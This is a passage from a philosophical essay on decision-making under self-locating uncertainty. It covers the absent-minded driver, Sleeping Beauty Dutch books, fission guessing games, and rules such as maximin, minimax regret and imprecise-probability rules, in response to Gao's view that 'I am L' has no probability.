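The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He has no reason to prefer it either, which is the result that disappointed Neal in the urn game. His beliefs are more informative when the plan is poor. If he had planned to toss a fair coin, he would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction. Leaving would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 2, so he could tell that he should continue more often.

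Oddly, the trip seems to be worth 8/5 at every junction when it was worth only 4/3 in the bar. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) quotes Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's description of this puzzle. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but on the road he would refuse it. Of the nine trips, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. But every trip that pays anything includes two junctions, so counting each trip's payoff once per junction gives 24 over fifteen junctions, or 8/5.

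Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no inconsistency between them. They give a related example in *The Forgetful Passenger*. Half the passenger's trips end at A after one junction, and the rest pass a second junction and end equally often at B or C. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 at C. At the start the ticket is a bad buy, because its expected prize is only $25. But if the passenger buys one at every junction, he makes

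½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5

on average. The ticket is worth $50 at the second junction, which more than makes up for the loss at the first. He is right to buy at a junction what he would refuse at the start.

### Matching beliefs to a way of choosing

The driver's calculation assumed that changing his action at one junction would not change what he does at the other. Aumann and his colleagues insist on this assumption because he can determine his action only at the junction where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that he would change his mind only this once, when he will face the same circumstances again.

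Suppose he assumes instead that whatever probability he chooses now will apply at both junctions. If he still believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first junction, the best value of p is 1/3, so he wants to continue only half as often as he planned. He would then reach the second junction less often, which changes his beliefs. His choice and his beliefs agree only when he continues with probability 4/9. This plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would get by tossing a coin. His mistake is to count the second junction twice, once in his beliefs and again when he assumes that he is choosing for both junctions.

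He can avoid this by leaving the probability of each complete trip as it was in the bar, at 1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel. Every trip includes a junction, so reaching one doesn't rule out any trip. If he then chooses for both junctions at once, he is again maximising 4p − 3p², and he keeps to his plan of continuing with probability 2/3. But these halfer-style beliefs don't work with causal evaluation, which holds his choice at the other junction fixed. If he divides the probability of each trip equally among its junctions, he gives the first junction a probability of 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he will want to continue every time, but a plan of always continuing is worth only 1.

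Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues state the general result in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). They credit it to Oesterheld and Conitzer and trace it back to Piccione and Rubinstein. The paper defines two sets of beliefs.

- Under generalised thirding, the probability of being at a particular point is proportional to how often the plan takes the player there.
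- Under generalised double halving, the player rules out any course of events that never leads to her present situation and keeps the remaining ones in their original proportions.

If a player follows the best available advance plan and combines evidential choice with double halving, she will never want to change what she does in any one situation. Any plan that passes this test also passes the corresponding test for causal choice with thirding.

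The driver's case shows why thirding goes with causal choice. For any plan p, he reaches 1 + p junctions per trip on average, so he gives the first junction a probability of 1/(1 + p) and the second p/(1 + p). Continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p at the first and 1 at the second, while leaving is worth 0 and 4. The gain from continuing here instead of leaving is therefore

[(4 − 3p) + p − 4p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

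The numerator is the slope of V, the value of the advance plan, so the gain from deviating at a junction is that slope divided by the number of junctions he expects to reach. Where V is flat, he gains nothing by deviating. Tewolde and colleagues prove the corresponding relation for every game of this kind.

### Plans that pass the test but aren't the best

For the absent-minded driver, 2/3 is the only value of p that passes the causal test. In other games, a bad plan can pass it, as Conitzer himself points out in another comment.

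Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two three-way forks that the player can't tell apart, followed by a choice between X and Y. She gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She gets 1 for going right at the first fork and then choosing Y, and nothing for any other sequence. If she plans to take the centre path at any fork and to choose X, she earns nothing, but no single change would help. If she went left once, she would still take the centre path at the next fork, and if she went right at the first fork, she would still choose X. A causal thirder therefore sees no reason to change the plan. Yet if she tossed a coin between left and right at each fork and still chose X, she would go left and then right a quarter of the time, and earn 5/4 on average.

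An evidential halfer would notice this, because she considers changing what she does at both forks together. But she can get stuck too, if she plans to go right and choose Y, which earns her 1. She can't improve on that by changing only her behaviour at the forks or only her choice of letter. To reach 5/4 she would have to change both.

These players may also be exploitable. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) constructs bets that guarantee a loss for causal thirders in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) does the same for evidential deciders, both halfers and thirders. Conitzer's example relies on awakenings at which Beauty has different but symmetrical information, so her choice at one is still evidence about her choice at another.

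Even the guarantee that the best advance plan will pass the causal test assumes that a player who can't tell point A from point B when she is at A can't tell them apart at B either. But a driver's memory might fail differently. He might recognise the first junction when he is there but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board drops the assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds a case in which the best advance plan fails the test.

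Forgetting can make the best plan very hard to find. If a single player forgets nothing, a computer can find her best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Tewolde and colleagues show that if she can forget, even deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-hard. A fast general method for deciding this would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is NP-hard even in games of at most three moves in which all the player's decision points look the same to her.

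It is easier to find a plan that merely passes one of the tests. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, collects the results for a single player.

| What the player wants | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether a plan can reach a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A plan that passes the evidential test | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
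| A plan that passes the causal test | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that a computer can solve by making one small improvement after another until none is left, although this may take a very long time. The results for the evidential test assume a fixed number of options in each situation. Deciding whether a plan that passes either test reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

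This gives Conitzer a practical reason to call the beliefs useful. Gao recommends calculating the best strategy from the overall proportions, but that may be impossible in a large game. A player with thirder-style beliefs can still work out whether a small change in her behaviour would be an improvement, and make the change if so. Gao could reply that the player is only following the slope of the plan's value, which an onlooker could calculate without asking where she is now. The equation for the driver supports this reply, since the two calculations differ only by the factor 1 + p.

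### One payoff for both junctions

The absent-minded driver is a harder case for Gao than the car with the AI. There is only one man, and he ends up in one place. The expected value of 4/3 comes from his own randomising, so it reflects his interests rather than a group's. When he uses his self-locating probability of 3/5, he is evaluating a single act here and now, with his choice at the other junction held fixed. Gao said a valid self-locating probability should guide this kind of decision.

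Gao can still recommend the plan, because he accepts the probabilities of complete trips, which depend only on the randomising device. Double halving needs only those probabilities. But the argument that a driver with those beliefs should keep to the plan treats both junctions as one choice, while Gao evaluates choices causally. A causal evaluation requires the probability that this is the first junction, and Gao says the driver has no such probability. The driver therefore has a good plan, made at the bar, but can't check at the junction whether he should follow it. If he had mistakenly planned to toss a coin, he couldn't work out that he should continue more often.

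However, the driver's success with 3/5 doesn't show that L and R should use 1/2. At either junction, the driver wants to end up at home. If he is at the first junction and his later self makes the right choice, he benefits as much as his later self does. L and R have no such common interest, because the button that rewards L gives R nothing.

The general result relies on this feature. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues study, one player receives one payoff when the game ends. To treat fission as a game of this kind, we have to say what that payoff is. We could add L's winnings to R's, which is an aggregate objective, or we could begin the game with a fair lottery that makes the player either L or R and pays her accordingly, which is the random-sample assumption. The theorem applies in both cases, but only because we have already supplied what Gao says is missing.

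We can remove the common interest from the driver's case too. Suppose each junction has a coffee machine with two buttons. The left button works only at the first junction and the right button only at the second, and the driver cares only about having coffee now. If he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first junction, he should press left. Always pressing left also produces the most coffee per trip, one cup compared with an average of two thirds of a cup for always pressing right. But the driver at the second junction then gets nothing, and the cup he drank earlier is no use to him now. Getting the most coffee per trip therefore can't show that 3/5 is the right probability for him, since he cares only about having coffee now.

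Self-locating beliefs can also affect a causal choice in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study an approach in which you suspect that you are in a simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the closed box. If you are, taking only that box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in it. If you aren't, taking both boxes gains you a thousand. Let s be your probability of being in the simulation. Taking one box is better if 1,000,000s is more than 1,000(1 − s), so even a causal theorist could take one box whenever s is above 1/1001. But this works only if, when simulated, you care about the real person's winnings. If you care only about your own rewards, you gain nothing in the simulation by filling a box that someone else will open.

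### Beliefs without a plan to justify them

So far the driver's beliefs have seemed reasonable because they agree with a good plan made in advance. The LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this standard. It defends a combination that did badly above, in which Beauty thinks tails is more likely because it involves more awakenings and also treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening.

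The usual objection is a Dutch book that the post takes from the philosopher Briggs. With a margin of $1, the bets are as follows. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if it landed tails, so the second bet seems to be worth

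⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12 = $1.67

If she takes every bet, she loses $2 after heads ($17 − $19) and $2 after tails ($12 − $14). A causal thirder would value the second bet at −$2.33 and an evidential halfer at −$3.50, so both would refuse it.

According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, this doesn't show that Beauty is irrational. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. Otherwise, that policy is no longer available when she wakes, and she should choose the best available act. She has evidence that the coin landed tails, and she can infer from her decision what she does at the other awakening. On the post's view, she has no reason to ignore either fact for the sake of a plan she never had the chance to adopt.

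The post also argues that the objection makes Beauty's confidence that the coin landed tails depend on her decision theory and her concern for others, which would be strange. She double-counts only if she follows evidential decision theory and cares about the winnings from both awakenings. If she cared only about the winnings from her current awakening, or switched to causal decision theory, the same beliefs would no longer lead her into the trap.

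The post uses an example to show that people who don't update can also go against a good advance plan. Ten people are in a room, and God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, everyone does. Each person in a red jacket may take a bet that, in one version, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. But someone who gets a jacket, cares only about herself and still gives heads a probability of 1/2 will value the bet at $2 and accept it.

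Gao would refuse this bet. As with the hats, the people already existed, so a red jacket is ordinary evidence for tails. It lowers the probability of heads to 1/11 and makes the bet worth about −$0.45. The example counts against a rule that ignores the jacket, but Gao's rule takes it into account.

Dai objected in the comments that agents who foresee such choices will often change themselves so that they stop updating. He found it strange that, if updating is correct, hardly anyone would end up doing it, and wondered whether it might be correct only for people with selfish values. The poster replied that no earlier self had bound them, so they had no reason to act as if one had.

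Gao can agree with much of this defence, since he too denies that a plan's success establishes what I should believe. He disagrees with the post about what replaces the plan as a source of belief. The post suggests that "I" is defined by a first-person perspective, and that without further information this perspective is equally likely to belong to any observer in the world. Gao accepts this definition of "I" but rejects the equal probabilities.

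## Whether a rational choice needs probabilities

Even if Gao is right that "I am L" has no probability, I may still have a rational strategy for my own reward, because decision theorists have long studied how to choose without probabilities. They list the ways the world might be, which they call states, and what each act would bring about in each state. I can make such a list after the surgery, because the states are "I am L" and "I am R", and I know the reward for each answer in both.

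Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who knows that act A is better in one state and act B in another, but doesn't know which state is true. He writes that maximising is then "logically impossible", and that the planner can at most look for a reasonable way to choose. He and two colleagues have compared climate policies in this way, because climate scientists have many credible models and no agreed way to rank them. Gao could therefore be right that I can't maximise my own reward, even if some strategies are more reasonable than others.

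### Better whichever copy I am

One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nearly all researchers agree that one should rule out dominated acts when identifying them uses no resources. Suppose one button pays me £10 if I am L and £6 if I am R, while another pays £8 if I am L and £5 if I am R. I should press the first, and I don't need a probability of being L to decide this, because the first button pays more in either case and pressing a button can't change which copy I am.

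Gao reasons this way himself about short-lived Boltzmann brains. In the discussion of *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, a commenter asked whether he should still go to the gym if ten of them appear for every real version of him. Gao answered that "I am a Boltzmann brain" has no probability, but that if I am one, I will vanish almost at once and my decision won't matter to me, so I can decide as if I were not one. Going to the gym is better for me if I am an ordinary person and makes no difference otherwise, so it dominates staying at home.

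Here Gao has found a rational selfish strategy for someone who doesn't know who he is, but it works only if a Boltzmann brain has nothing at stake. It would fail if, for example, getting off the sofa were slightly unpleasant even for someone about to vanish.

| Act | Value if I am a Boltzmann brain | Value if I am an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the gym | −1 | 150 |
| Stay on the sofa | 0 | 50 |

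Neither act dominates now. If dominance is my only rule, a gain of 100 in one state can't count in favour of the gym, because I would lose 1 in the other.

### Guessing by the toss of a coin

Neither answer dominates in the first of the $1000 and $999 games, since each is right for a different copy. But I can toss a fair coin and say "I am L" after heads and "I am not L" after tails. I will be right on heads if I am L and on tails if I am R, so my chance of being right is 1/2 either way. I need no random-sample assumption because the chance comes from the coin.

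This guess also has the stable long-run frequency that Gao asks for. If the surgeon splits me every night and I toss a coin every morning, I should be right about half the time, even if I turn out to be L every day. Over a hundred mornings, I have about a 96 per cent chance of being right between 40 and 60 times. Gao could say that a figure like this described the group when critics counted the copies' histories, but here it describes me.

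Howard Raiffa used the same device in 1961 to criticise people who avoid bets with unknown odds. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) presents his argument with two urns. The first holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the second holds a hundred balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. You may bet on white, green or yellow, and many people choose white because they know that its chance is 49 per cent. But if you toss a coin to choose between green and yellow, you have a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the proportions in the second urn.

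The argument carries over to fission. Suppose I can take a lottery ticket with a 49 per cent chance of paying $999 instead of guessing. If I guessed by tossing a coin, I would have a 50 per cent chance of at least $999 whichever copy I was, so I have a selfish reason to turn the ticket down. Gao therefore can't say that all my strategies are equally reasonable, even though he denies that I have any probability of being L.

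### The best guarantee

A biased coin is slightly better to use than a fair one. Neither Gao nor the critic who devised the games considered randomised answers in their exchange, but two standard rules for choice under ignorance can be applied to such answers.

The first is maximin, which recommends the act whose worst result is best. If I don't randomise, the worst result of either answer is $0, and so is the result of saying nothing. Maximin therefore doesn't rule out silence, although guessing dominates it. In *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) suggest repairing the rule by discarding dominated acts. They also point out that randomising can often raise the guaranteed level.

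Let p be the probability with which I say "I am L". I can expect 1000p dollars if I am L and 999(1 − p) if I am R. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal:

1000p = 999(1 − p), so p = 999/1999

This is just under a half. It gives me an expected $499.75 whichever copy I am.

The second rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. My regret is the gap between what I receive and the most I could have received in the same state. Under the rule, I choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. If I am L, I could have had $1000, so my expected regret is 1000(1 − p). If I am R, I could have had $999, so my expected regret is 999p. The two are equal when p = 1000/1999, just over a half.

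| Strategy | Expected reward if I am L | Expected reward if I am R | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "I am L" | $1000 | $0 | $999 |
| Always say "I am not L" | $0 | $999 | $1000 |
| Toss a fair coin | $500 | $499.50 | $500 |
| Maximin | $499.75 | $499.75 | $500.25 |
| Minimax regret | $500.25 | $499.25 | $499.75 |

Maximin slightly favours denying that I am L, because a correct denial pays less, so R would otherwise do worse. Minimax regret slightly favours affirming it, because missing out on $1000 is worse than missing out on $999.

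Gao could reply that the amount the maximin strategy guarantees is not the most I could get. If I am L, always saying "I am L" would bring me twice as much, so the guaranteed amount is only the best I can do without knowing who I am. It is also an average, and in any single round I still receive $1000, $999 or nothing.

### One copy in four

In the second game there are four copies, and I win $1000 for correctly saying "I am LR" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not LR". The second answer pays the same whether I am LL, RL or RR, so my possible winnings still depend only on whether I am LR, and the equations don't change. Under maximin, I should say "I am LR" with probability 999/1999, and under minimax regret, with probability 1000/1999.

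The strategy that maximises the group's average does change. If all four copies follow maximin, each expects $499.75. If all of them deny being LR, they average $749.25. So someone who wants the highest average should always deny being LR, while someone who wants the best guarantee for herself should claim to be LR almost half the time. After ten splits, a player following maximin would still claim "I have been L every time" about half the time, although a denial would be right for 1023 of the 1024 copies. Maximin gives Gao's player a strategy here, but many people will not prefer it to having none.

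The number of copies doesn't affect the choice because maximin and minimax regret ignore how many states share the same payoffs. By Luce and Raiffa's reasoning, if I am completely ignorant, I can't say that "not LR" is more likely than "LR" merely because someone has divided "not LR" into three parts. The principle of indifference breaks this rule, since it gives "I am LR" a probability of 1/2 if I list two states and 1/4 if I list four. In the fission game, though, a believer in equal chances can reply that LL, RL and RR are three people, so the longer list isn't an arbitrary redescription of the shorter one.

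In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves that ignoring such divisions has a drawback. His proof applies to a case in which the surgeon splits me into L and R and then splits R into RL and RR.

| Bet | If I am L | If I am RL | If I am RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £1 |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | £2 |
| 3 | £2 | £2 | £1 |

While there are only L and R, bets 1 and 2 differ only in which copy gets the extra pound. Neither state is more probable for me than the other, so the bets are equally good. If it doesn't matter that R is later divided, they stay equally good. Bets 2 and 3 differ only in that the payoffs for L and RR are swapped, so they are equally good too, and bet 1 is therefore as good as bet 3. But bet 3 dominates bet 1, because it pays more if I am RL and never pays less.

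We must therefore give up at least one of five assumptions: that dividing a state makes no difference, that exchanging two such states makes no difference, that a third bet can't change the ranking of the first two, that "equally good" carries over from one pair of bets to the next, or that a dominating bet is better. Gustafsson rejects the first. Maximin violates the last, since it ranks bets 1 and 3 equally because both have a worst result of £1.

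The assumption about exchanging states is also a more direct problem for Gao. If both answers in the first game paid $999, they would differ only by exchanging L and R, so the assumption makes them equally good. Gao has to deny that they would be, because otherwise the extra dollar for "I am L" would make it the better answer. If both answers in the second game paid $999, then by similar reasoning I should deny being LR, because "I am LR" would be as good as "I am LL", and a denial would win in every case where "I am LL" wins and in two more. The extra dollar for "I am LR" prevents a strict proof for the actual game, but it would be surprising if one dollar reversed the answer.

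Gao can again reply that there is no ranking between the two $999 answers. Gustafsson sees no rational basis for leaving them unranked, because each advantage of one option is exactly matched in the other. Gao would say that they match only from the outside view, where L and R are interchangeable, whereas I am only one of them. I find this reply harder to accept than his rejection of the probability 1/2, because the exchange assumption requires much less than a probability, and even maximin and minimax regret satisfy it.

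### After the coin has landed

The coin also creates a problem, because if I apply maximin again after each toss, I never stop tossing. Suppose the coin lands heads, so that I am supposed to say "I am L". I still have no probability of being L. Saying "I am L" now guarantees nothing, while another toss would guarantee $499.75, so I would toss again.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people react to both sides of this problem. Some subjects could choose a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin to decide whether the experimenter bet on green or yellow. The others could not. Before choosing, some subjects in each group watched two videos. One explained that the toss gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever ball comes out, and the other explained that nobody can state a chance of winning once the coin has landed. Viewers without the coin option first watched an extra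 video, which explained that they could imagine a toss.

| Subjects | Bet on white, no videos | Bet on white, both explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Coin option available | 37% | 23% |
| No coin option | 45% | 58% |

Among those with the coin option, the share choosing it rose from 26 to 55 per cent. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that some people want someone else to randomise for them because they can't make themselves stick to a toss. Each of these groups had between 54 and 60 people, so the shifts in betting on white are only suggestive. The popularity of a choice also doesn't settle whether it is rational. But the experiment fits the theoretical point that having a coin doesn't bind someone to follow the toss.

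A machine that tosses the coin and answers for me would solve the problem, because choosing the machine is a single act with a guaranteed expected value. Without the machine, a follower of Gao is in a better position than a follower of maximin. After heads, she thinks neither answer is better, so she has no reason to toss again or to obey the coin. But if she does obey it, she will be right about half the time.

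### Rules that disagree

In the first game, maximin and minimax regret differ by about a twentieth of a percentage point, but in other games they can favour opposite choices. In an example adapted from Luce and Raiffa, one button pays me £100 if I am R and nothing if I am L, and the other pays me £1 either way. Maximin favours the certain £1, and would still do so if the £1 shrank to a fraction of a penny and the £100 grew to a million. Minimax regret favours the £100 button, because pressing it can cost me only £1, while pressing the other can cost me £99. If I may randomise, minimax regret requires pressing the £100 button 99 times in 100.

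The rules also give different answers about the gym. Maximin recommends staying on the sofa, because the worst result there is 0 and the worst at the gym is −1. The largest regret is 1 for going and 100 for staying, so minimax regret recommends going. Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a related objection, that maximin concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs however low they are. They show that if some states always pay less than all the others, one can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms that otherwise lead to maximin. This gives Gao some support for ignoring the Boltzmann brain even when it has a little at stake, though it doesn't require anyone to ignore it.

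Minimax regret has a different fault, which is that adding an option I won't choose can change which of the other options I should choose. Suppose the left button pays £10 if I am L, the right button pays £6 if I am R, and each pays nothing otherwise. The largest regret is £6 for pressing left and £10 for pressing right, so without randomising I should press left. Now suppose there is a third button that pays £13 if I am R but takes £20 from me if I am L. The largest regret for pressing left rises to £13, because I could have had £13 if I am R. The largest regret is still £10 for pressing right, and it is £30 for pressing the third button, so I should now press right. The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, considered this type of reversal a very serious objection.

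Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) examines which general conditions such rules satisfy. According to Luce and Raiffa's summary of his results, maximin, minimax regret, equal probabilities and a rule that weighs the best result against the worst each fail at least one of ten conditions. The equal-probabilities rule fails only the condition that duplicated states make no difference. That failure counts in its favour in the fission games, where one other copy and three are really different situations.

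### A range of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes models that represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, which is less drastic than assigning no probability. Someone might say only that her probability of being L lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If she has no view, her set might include every value from 0 to 1.

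She then needs a rule for choosing. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains one called maximality, under which she prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in her set, and she may choose any act unless she prefers another to it. In the first game, "I am L" has the higher expected value when the probability of being L is above 999/1999. Whether her set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0 to 1, it includes probabilities above and below that threshold, so she may give either answer. If the prize for "I am L" were raised to a million dollars, she would have to give that answer with the narrower set but not with the wider one, which includes 0. The wider set comes close to Gao's position, because with two states an act is better under every probability from 0 to 1 only if it pays more whichever copy she is.

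*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with other rules. Suppose my set of probabilities runs from 0 to 1 and I have three buttons. The first pays £10 if I am L, the second pays £10 if I am R, and the third pays £4 either way.

- Maximality permits all three, since no single button beats another under every probability.
- E-admissibility permits only acts that are best under at least one probability. It excludes the £4 button, because one of the £10 buttons is always worth at least £5.
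- Gamma-maximin looks at the lowest expected value of each act and chooses the £4 button.

If I can also toss a coin to choose between the two £10 buttons, I can expect £5 whichever copy I am. Maximality then excludes the £4 button too, and under gamma-maximin I choose the coin toss.

Now suppose the third button pays £9 instead of £4. Maximality and E-admissibility permit me to press either £10 button, but not to toss a coin between them, because £9 for certain beats an expected £5. This is strange, since the coin would only lead me to press a button I was already allowed to press. Luce and Raiffa favour an axiom that rules this out by making any random mixture of two acceptable acts acceptable too. Someone who follows Gao and permits every undominated act also violates this axiom.

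Permissive rules can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose someone offers me a bet that wins £15 if I am L and loses £10 if I am R, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. If every value from 0 to 1 is in my set, the rules let me refuse each bet on its own, but taking both would have gained me £5 for certain. Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible decision theory for imprecise probabilities avoids this kind of problem. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer that challenge. Gao too can criticise the refusals only by judging the two bets together, which is harder if I learn of the second only after refusing the first.

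### How much of "no rational strategy" survives

The mildest of the four readings of Gao's conclusion is the most defensible. No single answer to the first game is required of a selfish person who has no probability for being L. She may seek the best guaranteed outcome or the smallest maximum regret, or she may say "I am L" and hope. Nobody has shown that she must follow any one of these policies, and each rule that picks one has known faults.

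The claim that every option is permitted applies only to options that no other option dominates. If I care only about my expected winnings and can commit myself to the coin, the coin dominates silence, the 49 per cent ticket, and a flat fee of $400 for not guessing, so those three are not permitted. The goal is well defined throughout, since we can state what I would receive as L and as R.

The reading that fits Gao's texts best, that a strategy has no standard of success, needs a restriction too. It may hold for always saying "I am L", which has no expected value for me if I have no probability of being L, but it doesn't hold for guessing by coin toss, since Gao should accept that the coin has a long-run rate of success. He can still deny that the coin is better than always saying "I am L". That policy might win every round or none, and without a probability I can't calculate a value for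 it to compare with the coin's $499.75.
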